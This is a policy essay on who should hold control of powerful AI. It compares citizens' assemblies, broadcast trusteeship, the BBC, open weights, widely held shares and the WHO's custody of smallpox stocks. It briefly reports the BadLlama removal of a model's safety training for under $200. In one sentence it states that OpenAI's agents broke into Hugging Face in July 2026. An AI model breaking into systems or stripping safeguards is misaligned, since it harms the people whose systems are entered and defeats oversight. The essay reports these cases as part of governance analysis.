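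In 2019 President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a French climate assembly "without filter", and whether his government kept that promise is disputed. The assembly's 150 members made 149 proposals. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay in favour of assemblies, says that more than 60 percent of the proposals took effect, but in 2021 the members rated the government's response 3.3 out of 10. Both judgements could be fair, since a government can adopt most proposals and still weaken the most important ones.

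AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what principles an AI model should follow. A model trained on their answers was less biased in some areas than one trained on the company's own principles. But Anthropic wrote its January 2026 principles for Claude internally, with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself, as Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*. The basic problem with these exercises, as DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* points out, is that the companies set the agenda and don't have to follow the results.

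### A citizens' assembly for the world

Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale University, is the leading advocate of choosing people by lot to govern AI. She and the philosopher John Tasioulas have suggested a citizens' assembly that would replace OpenAI's appointed directors or sit alongside them, as Democracy Without Borders describes. In August 2026 Landemore published a plan for the whole world, with three stages:

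- **Within months.** AI companies use their own models to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never do.
- **Next.** People from around the world discuss the resulting draft with one another online.
- **Over several years.** Countries hold their own assemblies, and referendums where possible, and then a global assembly approves, changes or replaces the draft.

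The result would have no legal force. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but campaigners and governments have cited for decades. She admits that the first stage would miss people who don't use AI, and that the models might distort the answers. The process would also depend on the companies whose power it was meant to limit, so she wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly.

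In September she and Tang proposed a more urgent job for an assembly, helping to slow the race between AI developers. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026) compares the race to a stag hunt, a game theory problem from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, while any of them can catch a hare alone. They would all rather have the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will chase a hare.

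Suppose each of two laboratories gains 10 if both slow down, nothing if it slows down alone, and 4 if it races, whatever the other does. If a laboratory thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 10*p* on average, which is better than racing when *p* is above 40 percent. Nobody needs to force the laboratories to slow down if something can raise their confidence in each other above that level.

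Landemore and Tang think this takes verification and a witness that every side believes. If AI companies engage their own evaluators and set the limits they are judged against, the results won't reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would work by assurance instead of coercion, so no world authority would have to take control of AI.

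The proposal depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government values being ahead more than a shared slowdown, it will race even when it is certain that its rival would stop. Stalin seems to have felt this way about the atomic bomb in 1946, and no witness would have changed his mind. Landemore and Tang answer that a lead in AI is worth less than it looks, because the race might also ruin the country that is ahead. The assembly can help only if leaders in Washington and Beijing come to believe that.

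The membership of a global assembly would also be a political problem. If 100 members matched the world's population, about 18 would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. American officials might not trust the assembly's verdict, and they would have reason to ask whether its Chinese members could speak freely at home. A more even split between the United States and China might reassure both governments, but the assembly would then represent humanity less well.

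Like ICANN's user groups, an assembly would be too slow for an emergency. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) suggests that the assembly set limits in advance, let officials act quickly within them, and review afterwards whether they kept to them. Somebody else would still have to hold the model weights. The assembly would tell that custodian what it may do, and would need a government or a court to enforce its decisions if the custodian refused.

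## The case for spreading control instead of entrusting it

Some critics think looking for a better custodian is a mistake, even if the custodian would take its rules from a citizens' assembly, because when a custodian with sole control fails, the failure affects everyone who depends on it. They would spread control of the technology as widely as possible and let competition and ordinary law deal with misuse.

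On this view, people are safest when they can leave a supplier they distrust for another without having to prove that it did anything wrong. Removing a bad custodian is harder, because they have to find out what it did and persuade an enforcer to act. Competitors also make different mistakes, so people can compare the results. When a sole custodian decides for everybody, nobody can see how the alternative would have turned out.

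Ordinary law would still apply. A court can jail a poisoner or make a careless manufacturer pay damages without anyone deciding beforehand who is fit to own chemicals. This works as long as the police can find the culprit and the harm is small enough to compensate.

Encryption is a good example for this side. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would scramble telephone calls but let police with legal authority listen in. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, so neither could eavesdrop alone. The programmer Philip Zimmermann had already given away an encryption program, PGP, in 1991. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years over export controls before dropping the case. Hardly anyone wanted the Clipper chip, and in 2000 the government lifted most of its controls on exporting encryption. Strong encryption now protects bank payments and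 private messages around the world. The example favours this side, though, because encryption is mainly a defence.

American broadcasting is a longer test, because the government tried a custodial duty there for sixty years before dropping most of it.

### Radio licences as a public trust

Two nearby radio stations on the same frequency drown each other out. By the mid-1920s this was happening in many American cities, and courts had ruled that the Secretary of Commerce, Herbert Hoover, lacked the power to stop it. Hoover had called radio "a public concern impressed with the public trust". Congress adopted this idea in the Radio Act of 1927 and kept it in the Communications Act of 1934, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). According to the agency's history, *Broadcast radio and television*, a company got free use of a frequency for a fixed period and in exchange ran the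 station as a trustee for the public.

Stations had to serve the "public interest, convenience or necessity", and regulators had to work out what that meant. In 1929 they refused a Chicago trade union station more power and longer hours because it served one group instead of the general public. In 1940 the FCC told stations not to broadcast editorials. It reversed itself in 1949 and adopted the fairness doctrine, which required stations to cover important controversial issues and give opposing views a reasonable chance to be heard.

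The doctrine reached the Supreme Court because of a 15-minute programme that a small Pennsylvania station broadcast in November 1964. In it, the evangelist Billy James Hargis attacked Fred Cook, a journalist who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate. The airtime had cost $7.50, and the station offered to sell Cook time to reply at the same price. Cook wanted it free, and the FCC took his side.

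In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court ruled 8–0 for the FCC. The judges reasoned that if a hundred people want to broadcast and there are only ten frequencies, the government has to turn most of them away, and may therefore require the ten it licenses to act as a "proxy or fiduciary" for their communities. Broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversy if it meant giving away airtime. The judges thought this speculative, but said they could reconsider if experience proved it true. Five years later the court struck down a Florida law that gave political candidates a right of reply in newspapers, which needed no licence.

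### How the duty worked in practice

The FCC could punish a bad trustee by refusing to renew its licence, but renewals "were, as a rule, granted" (Hazlett and Sosa, 1998, *"Chilling" the Internet?*). In one exception, a station owner named Burden lost his licences for misconduct that included slanting election news towards his preferred candidates (Suhr, *Broadcast License Revocation Fact Check*).

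The FCC was supposed to make stations serve the public, but it sometimes protected them from the public instead. In one case, viewers had to beat the agency in court twice to enforce the trust themselves. Black viewers in Jackson, Mississippi, complained in 1964 that the television station WLBT kept the civil rights movement off the air. The FCC renewed the station's licence for a year and refused to give the viewers a hearing. In 1966 a federal appeals court ruled that they had a right to take part. The FCC then held a hearing and renewed the licence again, and in 1969 the court overturned that decision.

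Democrats used the fairness doctrine to organise complaints against conservative stations before the 1964 election, according to Hazlett and Sosa, who draw on a 1975 book by Fred Friendly, a former president of CBS News. The Democrats sent 1,035 letters and obtained 1,678 hours of free airtime. Bill Ruder, a former official in the Kennedy administration, said the plan was to "challenge and harass" these stations until controversial programmes became too expensive. The Democratic National Committee had also ordered 50,000 copies of Cook's book in advance and helped him with his complaints. The Supreme Court apparently did not know this.

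Richard Nixon's White House used similar methods. His aide Charles Colson telephoned the heads of CBS about once a month, sometimes threatening their licences. In 1973 CBS stopped broadcasting analysis immediately after the president's speeches, though its chairman denied giving in to pressure. Nixon's allies challenged the licences of the *Washington Post*'s Florida television stations three times, and the stations won at considerable expense.

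A station could therefore neglect its community with little risk, but it might have to spend heavily on lawyers if it annoyed someone powerful. Presidents appoint the FCC's members, so defenders of trusteeship can fairly blame the choice of enforcer. But any custodian of an important technology will need an enforcer, and politicians will want to influence that one too.

### The end of the fairness doctrine

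In *A Marketplace Approach to Broadcast Regulation* (1982), Mark Fowler, whom President Reagan had put in charge of the FCC, and his legal assistant Daniel Brenner proposed abandoning the trustee model. They denied that scarcity made broadcasting special. Land and steel are scarce too, and people bid for them, whereas the government had been giving frequencies away. Fowler and Brenner wanted stations to have secure rights that they could sell, and to pay a fee for the spectrum. Broadcasters already had to attract audiences to make money, so the FCC could let audiences decide what served the public. (One difficulty is that advertisers paid for the programmes. A station earned more by attracting the people advertisers wanted than by giving a smaller audience something it valued highly.)

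In 1985 the FCC concluded that the fairness doctrine discouraged stations from covering controversial subjects. Most of the evidence was testimony from broadcasters, who wanted the rule abolished, but some of it was specific. Before Californians voted on a bottle recycling scheme, its supporters wired 500 stations to demand free airtime if the stations ran the drinks industry's advertisements. Two-thirds of the stations then refused the advertisements.

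The FCC abolished the fairness doctrine in August 1987. An appeals court upheld the decision in 1989 without ruling on whether the doctrine was constitutional (Magarian, 2012). The Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*, and Congress twice failed to restore the doctrine.

In *Was the Fairness Doctrine a "Chilling Effect"?* (1997), Hazlett and Sosa counted how many radio stations had news, talk or public affairs as a main format before and after the doctrine ended. On AM radio, these formats made up 4.3 percent of the total in 1975, 6.7 percent in 1987 and 27.6 percent in 1995. An earlier reform, which scrapped guidelines on how much non-entertainment programming stations should carry, had made little difference in 1981. Hazlett and Sosa conclude that the fairness doctrine had been suppressing discussion, and they compare it to a tax on controversial speech.

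Their figures for FM radio make this less convincing. FM stations were freed from the same rule, but news and talk rose only from 4.6 to 7.4 percent of FM formats between 1975 and 1995. FM had better sound and had taken much of the music audience, so AM stations needed something else to broadcast. National syndication also let a local station buy a popular host's show for less than the cost of producing its own. A media lawyer quoted by Pew Research Center thinks syndication was the real cause.

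The study also measured the amount of talk, whereas the doctrine was supposed to make coverage balanced as well as plentiful. A station with three conservative hosts counted the same as one that broadcast a debate. The study is good evidence that stations did not need the doctrine to discuss politics, but it does little to show whether listeners heard both sides.

Competition did not keep radio ownership spread out. In 1996 Congress removed the national limit on how many radio stations one company could own, which had been about 40. Within a few years Clear Channel owned about 1,200. People who rely on competition to prevent concentrated power also need laws that preserve competition.

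Broadcasters are still public trustees in law, and the government has recently shown more interest in the idea. In September 2025 FCC chairman Brendan Carr threatened action over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel, and the ABC network took his show off the air for several days. That December the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission's (FCC's) Authority Over Broadcasters' Programming* (2025) explained the agency's powers to a Congress concerned by President Trump's reported comments about revoking licences. In April 2026 the FCC ordered ABC's stations to apply early for renewal. A month later, the FCC (2026) reminded all broadcasters that they were "public trustees" and "not permanent owners" of the spectrum. These events support the critics better than the programming figures do, because they show a president's appointees using a duty to the public against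 broadcasters he dislikes.

### The BBC as a single trustee

Britain dealt with scarce frequencies by creating a single custodian. In 1926 a committee under the Earl of Crawford recommended a public corporation to act as "Trustee for the national interest", and the British Broadcasting Corporation began work under a royal charter on 1 January 1927. It had no shareholders and sold no advertising in Britain. Households with a radio paid a licence fee, so the BBC, unlike American stations, did not have to choose between its audience and its profits.

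But the government set the fee and decided whether to renew the charter. During the General Strike of 1926, the BBC was still a private company waiting to hear about its future. Its head, John Reith, kept the leader of the opposition, Ramsay MacDonald, off the air because the government objected.

The BBC was also slow to supply programmes that its managers did not value. In 1964 pirate stations on ships off the coast began playing pop music all day and soon had millions of listeners. Parliament outlawed them in 1967, and the BBC started its own pop station that September. The trustee had learned from its competitors what many of its beneficiaries wanted. Britain kept the BBC and also licensed commercial rivals, so a country can have a custodian without giving it sole control.

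### Open weights and competition in AI

When a company releases an AI model with open weights, anyone can download it, run it on their own computer, study it and change it. The company can't later raise the price or cut users off. Supporters of open release consider this better protection than a board of trustees because it doesn't depend on anyone's continued goodwill.

Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024), saying that if everyone has similar models, governments and large institutions can use their greater computing power to hold off criminals. He acknowledged that giving models away cost Meta less than it would cost a competitor, because selling access to them was not Meta's business. The same difference in computing power limits how far open weights can spread control, since the few who own enough chips to run a frontier model on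 a large scale would keep much of their advantage.

OpenAI defends competition without going so far. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that competition "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power". They also call for shared safety standards and for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) becomes relative to humans. Competition would not produce such limits, since each company could win customers by exceeding them.

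Another OpenAI publication, *Introducing AI Futures*, opposes both control by any "one company or oligopoly" and a world in which any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of others. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this middle position, which leaves room for a few large companies with powerful models. But both dangers are real, and measures against one can make the other worse.

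Openness can also speed up the race between developers. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom expected openness to be mostly beneficial in the short term. But he thought that if laboratories later shared their code and science, they might be so close together that any laboratory pausing for safety would lose its lead. He was more favourable to openness about safety methods, which a laboratory can share without helping its rivals overtake it.

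### Bostrom's proposal for widely held shares

Bostrom has since proposed spreading ownership of a company instead of the technology. Under the model in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), investors around the world could buy shares in one or more companies developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI about as capable as people at nearly every intellectual task. The host government would set safety rules, the companies would have stronger corporate governance than usual, and investors would have some protection against a government seizing their property. Countries could add international agreements where possible.

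*Open global investment comparisons and critique* explains that foreign governments could invest too. Bostrom thinks the plan is robust because it relies on property rights that people have already tested. The worldwide consortium and the Manhattan-style project, by contrast, would both need new institutions. Bostrom describes present arrangements as an imperfect version of his model. He is not strongly convinced by the proposal, but he wanted to work it out in detail so that people could compare it with the alternatives.

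The plan gives outsiders a reason to want the leading company to succeed. A foreign government that owns 5 percent of it will share in the profits, so it has less to gain from sabotaging the company or starting a reckless project of its own.

Spreading shares more widely does much less to spread control. Someone who put $100 into a company worth $2 trillion would own one part in 20 billion, and people without savings would own nothing. Small shareholders also have little reason to monitor managers, as agency theory predicts, so wider ownership could give managers more freedom. And foreign investors would depend on the host government to respect their rights when the technology became most valuable. But the company would keep its model weights, so it could still withdraw a dangerous model.

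### When nobody can recall the technology

Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded its weights, so the scientists' argument for waiting applies here too. Users may also be able to remove the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Pranav Gade and colleagues removed the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Ordinary law is a poor remedy for the worst cases, because a court can't compensate millions of people who have died.

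Those who favor spreading control usually reply that defenders get the technology too. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI argues that a future with widely distributed power is safer because more people can help build resilience. In computer security, for example, an engineer might use a model to find a flaw and write one fix that protects everyone who installs it. Secrecy is also risky, because if a thief steals a model that only its custodian had, the people he attacks will have had no chance to prepare.

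The reply is much weaker for biology. Someone who makes a dangerous virus has to succeed only once, while defenders have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and persuade people to take it. The first widely used COVID-19 vaccines were approved about eleven months after the virus's genetic sequence was published, which was exceptionally fast. Giving both sides the same model would not have sped up the trials or manufacturing much.

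A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a model on its own servers before anyone else has the weights. OpenAI tried a simple form of delay with its language model GPT-2, which it announced in February 2019. It released larger versions in stages and published the full weights in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm, and fears about that model turned out to be exaggerated. But OpenAI had to control the weights during those nine months, so even a policy of eventual release requires a temporary custodian.

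Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by gathering evidence on each use of AI separately. For computer security, they could measure how long attackers with a new model take to exploit a flaw and how long hospitals and power companies take to fix it. If attackers need three days and hospitals need thirty, releasing the model would leave hospitals exposed for twenty-seven days. Giving defenders a month's head start would then be worthwhile, while a permanent monopoly on the model might add little protection.

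The risk of releasing a model also depends on how much it adds to what a criminal can already do with textbooks, search engines and older models. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, calls this the marginal risk and finds that existing research was too limited to estimate it for most kinds of misuse. It depends partly on how soon other developers match frontier models, because if a rival will publish a similar model in three months, holding one back delays access only until then.

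The case for spreading control is strong for a model that translates or writes software. It is weak for one that can design a virus, because when a model could help someone start an epidemic, the size of the worst case matters more than the average. To change that, supporters of open release would need to show that defenders could contain an outbreak before it killed many people, or that the model gave an attacker no important help.

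## Whether a dangerous technology can be kept in a few hands

A custodian can refuse to sell, share or use a technology, but this protects nobody if others can get it elsewhere. The smallpox virus is the longest test of whether a few holders can keep something dangerous to themselves. Since 1984, only two laboratories, one American and one Russian, have had permission to keep it.

### From 75 laboratories to two

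Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, and perhaps 300 million people in the twentieth century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The virus that causes it, variola, infects only humans, so it has no animal source, and it can't be mined like uranium. After vaccination teams working with the World Health Organization (WHO) stopped the last natural outbreak, in Somalia in 1977, the virus remained only in laboratory freezers.

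Janet Parker, a medical photographer who worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory at the University of Birmingham in England, fell ill with the disease in August 1978 and died on 11 September. Her mother caught it and survived. Henry Bedson, who ran the laboratory, killed himself. Government investigators found serious lapses and thought the virus had probably travelled through a duct, but a court later cleared the university, and nobody has established how Parker was infected. WHO had already refused to make the laboratory one of its smallpox centres, and Bedson was due to stop his smallpox work at the end of that year.

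WHO was asking laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to an approved centre, and Parker's death made the request hard to refuse. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* (Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, 2022) reports that 75 laboratories had the virus in 1975 and that only two did by 1984, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and a research institute in Moscow. No treaty forced governments to cooperate, but few of them had much use for a virus that no longer made anyone ill and might escape from a laboratory.

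Having fewer laboratories greatly reduces the chance of an accident. Suppose each laboratory has a 1 percent chance of letting the virus escape in a given year. With 75 laboratories, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53 percent, compared with about 2 percent for two laboratories.

The two custodians still had considerable freedom. In September 1994 Russian ministries ordered the Moscow smallpox stock moved to Vector, a virology centre at Koltsovo in Siberia. WHO inspected the laboratory the following year and formally made it a repository in 1997. If an international body had owned the stock, it would presumably have approved the laboratory before the virus arrived.

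### Permission and inspection

The laboratories need WHO's permission to experiment on the live virus. They send their proposals to WHO, where an expert committee set up in 1999 debates them. WHO then refuses permission or grants it for a defined purpose and period (Moss and Smith, 2021, *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*). In 2018 the committee assessed ten projects, and WHO approved them all.

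WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) gives the main restrictions. Scientists may work with live virus only in the high-security laboratories at the two sites, and may not genetically engineer it. No other laboratory may hold more than 20 percent of the virus's DNA. WHO expects countries to write these rules into their own laws or guidelines, but it can't make them. No court could enforce the rules against the American or Russian government, so the two laboratories are stewards of the virus rather than trustees.

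Staff from both laboratories also sit on the committee that reviews their work. WHO made them permanent representatives in 2021, and several other members worked for their own governments' agencies, according to WHO (2022). The committee would be difficult to fill without the laboratories' staff, since few other people have recent experience with the virus.

In 2007 the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member countries, told WHO to inspect both sites every two years. International experts usually visit after a laboratory has shut down for maintenance, because they can then enter rooms that would otherwise be too dangerous, but this means they don't see anyone handling the virus.

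WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017. Two people from the Russian repository came as observers, and two inspectors entered the long-term store. The team graded faults from 1, where an improvement was advisable, to 3, where the laboratory had to act immediately. It found nothing new at level 3, but several older problems remained:

- Staff training records lacked the trainers' signatures.
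- The CDC had not supplied a document the inspectors wanted on how it fumigated the isolation hospital's rooms.
- Connectors on the air hoses had repeatedly trapped the gloves of people in protective suits. The CDC was replacing them, so the inspectors closed this complaint.

These faults are fairly minor, and the inspectors returned to check each one. The most recent inspection in Atlanta, from 27 April to 1 May 2026, again found nothing that needed immediate correction (WHO, 2026). The team asked the CDC for a plan to address some lesser issues.

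WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists no visit to Vector, the Russian repository, between February 2019 and October 2023, although the rule called for one every two years. WHO postponed its inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. In September 2019, a gas explosion during repairs at Vector had injured a worker and broken windows. Russian officials said there was nothing dangerous in that part of the building, and WHO's inspectors did not visit until four years later.

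### The deadlines for destroying the virus

WHO meant the laboratories that hold the smallpox virus to be temporary custodians. In 1986 a WHO committee concluded that nobody needed the live virus anymore. One of its members had consulted about 60 virologists in 21 countries, and only five wanted to keep it indefinitely. WHO's experts and member countries went on to set four deadlines for destroying the virus, all of which passed with the stocks still in storage.

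| Deadline for destruction | Who set it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1993 | The expert committee, in 1990 | Virologists disagreed, and the committee reconsidered |
| 30 June 1995 | The expert committee, in 1994 | WHO's executive board could not agree |
| 30 June 1999 | The World Health Assembly, in 1996 | The Assembly allowed more time for research |
| End of 2002 | The World Health Assembly, in 1999 | The Assembly extended the research and set no new date |

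In its 2002 resolution, included in the National Library of Medicine's *Smallpox*, the World Health Assembly still called keeping the smallpox virus "temporary" and promised to set a new date for destroying it once countries could agree on one. In 2011 the Assembly repeated that the laboratories should eventually destroy the virus. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for further research, and it plans to review the question by 2029, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

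The United States pressed to delay destroying the remaining stocks of smallpox virus in the 1990s because it feared that a few countries had secretly kept the virus as a weapon, according to a summary published by the Virtual Biosecurity Center. It wanted live virus to develop better drugs and vaccines. This research led to the first smallpox drug, which American regulators approved in 2018, and a second, which they approved in 2021.

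The research has succeeded, but the virus is no closer to being destroyed. In 2018 most of the expert committee thought live virus was not needed to develop safer vaccines, except in studies already under way. Members were divided about diagnostic tests, and most thought drug research still required the virus. In 2021, with the second drug approved, the committee noted that the programme was meeting its objectives. By then the programme's products were also useful against mpox, a related disease. WHO's *Progress reports* (2025) records that countries at the 2024 Assembly cited this benefit and asked for more research. Each extension may have been sensible, but a custodian whose task ends when the research ends can nearly always find more research to do.

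Supporters of destroying the official smallpox stocks argue that keeping them sets a bad example. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major*, a 2011 article, warned that a hostile government might point to the stocks to justify building its own biological weapons. It also argued that once the stocks were gone, everyone would know that any new case was deliberate. That goes too far, because a forgotten sample could also infect someone.

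Shchelkunova and Shchelkunov, who work at Vector, call destroying the remaining smallpox stocks pointless because someone else may have kept the virus or could make it again. Others have worried about bodies thawing in the Siberian permafrost, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). But a sample hidden elsewhere doesn't make the ones in Atlanta and Koltsovo safer. The possibility of such a sample is a reason to have vaccines and drugs ready, and it justifies keeping live virus only if scientists need the virus to develop them.

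### After the American withdrawal from WHO

The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). When President Trump ordered the withdrawal a year earlier, health experts feared it would end international oversight of the Atlanta laboratory. Talk With Rattan's *Trump's W.H.O. Exit Throws Smallpox Defenses Into Upheaval* (2025) quotes former CDC director Thomas Frieden as saying that Americans had to be part of WHO to inspect the Russian laboratory.

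So far the inspections have continued. A WHO team visited Koltsovo in November 2025 and Atlanta three months after the American withdrawal took effect. The formal change is smaller than it looks, because the arrangement depended on American consent even when the United States was a member.

But the United States no longer has a vote in the Assembly that will decide what to recommend in 2029, and it may feel less bound by a decision it had no part in. If it turned inspectors away, Russia would have an excuse to do the same. David Evans, a virologist who has inspected the Atlanta laboratory twice, doubted that withdrawal would make a leak more likely. He valued the cooperation mainly because it kept the two sides talking and made secret work easier to rule out. The 2026 visit is encouraging, though it did not test what would happen if inspectors demanded something expensive that the CDC opposed.

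A smallpox outbreak would also test the relationship between the United States and WHO, because many countries would rely on American vaccine. Before withdrawing from WHO, the United States had promised its emergency stockpile enough vaccine for 20 million people, according to the National Academies' *Future State of Smallpox Medical Countermeasures* (2024).

### Virus outside the two laboratories

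In the summer of 2014, a scientist clearing out a cold room at the National Institutes of Health in Bethesda found a box of old vials. Sixteen were labeled as variola, the smallpox virus, or might have contained it. Six still held live virus after several decades, including a strain scientists had not seen before. The CDC tested the vials and destroyed them in front of witnesses from WHO.

For thirty years the official count of two laboratories holding smallpox virus had been wrong. Nobody had stolen or hidden the missing samples, which were on a campus owned by one of the two custodian governments. WHO's inspectors would not have found them, because they visit only the places where governments say the virus is. The International Atomic Energy Agency had the same difficulty in Iraq. Talk With Rattan reports that a federal intelligence assessment concluded that Russia probably hides some smallpox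 virus for military use. A visit to the declared store at Vector could not settle whether this is true.

Scientists have also rebuilt a related virus from synthetic DNA. When existing samples were the only source of smallpox, a perfect custodian of all of them could have guaranteed that nobody else would ever have it, but no custodian can guarantee that now. Guarding the two stocks still prevents accidents and theft, and stealing the virus would take much less skill than making it. When the Assembly set the 1999 deadline for destroying the stocks, it could reasonably have hoped that this would put smallpox out of reach for good, but destroying them would no longer do so.

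Preventing the return of smallpox therefore depends partly on people who never held the virus, such as companies that make DNA to order and can check their customers' orders. Governments must also track their laboratory equipment. In October 2026, CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* covered a report that American agencies had failed to do so. AI makes the job harder. The National Academies' *Action Needed to Improve U.S. Smallpox Readiness and Diagnostics, Vaccines, and Therapeutics* (2024) expects AI models to help scientists understand how the virus might evolve during an outbreak, but warns that they could also help someone trying to defeat existing treatments.

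If these measures fail, vaccines can still limit the damage. In 2019 WHO estimated that countries had 600 to 700 million doses of smallpox vaccine between them. Few other dangerous technologies have a remedy that governments can stockpile.

### Copying, detecting and remaking

Custody of the smallpox virus has protected fairly well against accidents, but less well against hidden stocks and new ways of making the virus. How well custody would work for another technology depends on whether people can copy it, whether inspectors can find it, and whether outsiders can make it from scratch.

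| Thing held | Copying it | Detecting it | Making it independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or enriched uranium | Impossible; a thief has only what he takes | Often possible, because it is radioactive and the plants that make it are large | Takes a government years and a large industry |
| Virus stock | Easy for a trained person, because the virus multiplies | Very hard; one vial looks much like another | Once impossible, now a growing risk |
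| Patented invention | Easy, because the patent is public, but unlawful without permission | Usually easy, because sellers have to find customers | Possible, but an independent inventor still needs permission until the patent expires |
| Model weights | Quick and exact | Very hard; the copy is a file on a disk | Takes many chips and skilled people, but becomes cheaper every year |

Plutonium is easier to guard than an AI model because stolen plutonium leaves a measurable shortage. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb, so an inspector who weighs a store and finds it ten kilograms short knows that something is seriously wrong. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so its custodian might learn of the theft only when somebody used the copy. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, and an ordinary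 fast connection of one gigabit a second could send it anywhere in the world in a little over two hours.

A patent holder can control a technology without keeping it secret. The Insulin Committee published its method and could still stop a company from selling insulin without a licence. But its power depended on manufacturers wanting to trade openly in countries with working courts. A patent on a dangerous virus would not deter a terrorist, and a patent on a method of training AI would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service from using it.

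Custody of model weights is most like custody of a virus, because one escaped copy can become any number of copies. Unlike plutonium, an AI model can also act outside its custodian's computers without anyone stealing it, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### RAND's conditions and the nuclear analogy

Many proposals for controlling AI copy the controls on nuclear material. Vermeer, whose study for the research organisation RAND compared AI with four earlier technologies, thinks a broad international structure of this kind may suit AI that meets three conditions:

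1. It poses serious risks of broad harm.
2. People need substantial resources to acquire and use it.
3. It has physical assets that somebody can monitor and control.

A frontier model meets these conditions while a company is training it, because training needs huge data centres that inspectors could visit. The second condition fails once the weights are public, because anyone can then download the model and run it on rented machines. The third then becomes much less useful. A model can therefore be suitable for nuclear-style control one month and permanently unsuitable the next, unlike plutonium, which does not lose its scarcity in this way.

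Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. The same differences between the two technologies come up repeatedly in these works: AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, it changes very quickly, and governments don't agree about its danger as they did about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima. Several of the works express doubt that an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could keep up with AI.

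Hatz still defends comparing AI to nuclear technology, because the comparison gives people precise terms for rivalry between states and has made bold ideas such as international ownership respectable enough to discuss. Nuclear history can also be useful where the two technologies differ, because it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI.

This is a reasonable defence, but it sets a low standard, since almost any history can teach by contrast. The review also can't show how often the analogy misleads people, because Hatz selected works that drew on a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI. Most of their writers had presumably decided that the comparison was worth making.

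Hatz describes an argument by the philosopher Toby Ord, who studied how Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that a leading AI project would leak its main ideas even with security as tight as the wartime bomb laboratory's, and its rivals would stay close behind. A custodian that planned to do the safety research once it was ahead would have very little time to do it.

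Others think the nuclear experience supports controlling chips. The works in Hatz's review that favour this approach point out that advanced chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make. Mauricio Baker, who studied how countries verified nuclear arms agreements, argued in 2023 that checking an AI treaty could be about as manageable if inspectors concentrated on hardware. But chips aren't radioactive, so a hidden data centre would be harder to detect than hidden plutonium. Controlling chips also can't reverse the release of a trained model, and such a release has no close nuclear equivalent.

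### The lag of open models

The time open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones is one measure of how long custody of a frontier model's weights can delay the spread of its capabilities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in 2024 that open models were between 5 and 22 months behind, depending on the test. In October 2025, using an index that combines many tests, it put the average lag at about three months. In late 2026 the best open models, most of them Chinese, were still some months behind.

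Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, so an open model may catch up on an index before it is as useful in practice. The two estimates also used different methods, so they don't prove that the gap shrank from a year to three months. But even the longest estimate of the gap is under two years, while WHO has kept smallpox in two official laboratories for more than forty years.

The lag also depends on whether companies with a lot of computing power keep publishing open models. If every developer able to train a frontier model kept its weights private, outsiders would have to steal a model or build their own. But all of those developers would have to hold back, and one that was behind would be tempted to publish to win users from the leaders. The arithmetic of the 75 laboratories applies here too. If ten companies each have a 10 percent chance of releasing or losing a frontier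 model within a year, the chance that at least one does is about 65 percent.

Few companies can do this, because computing power is highly concentrated. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues studied about 500 of the world's large AI computing clusters in 2025. Companies owned about 80 percent of the computing power in them, up from 40 percent in 2019. The United States had about 75 percent and China 15 percent. These shares are approximate, because the data covered perhaps a tenth to a fifth of the world's total and companies have built a great deal since.

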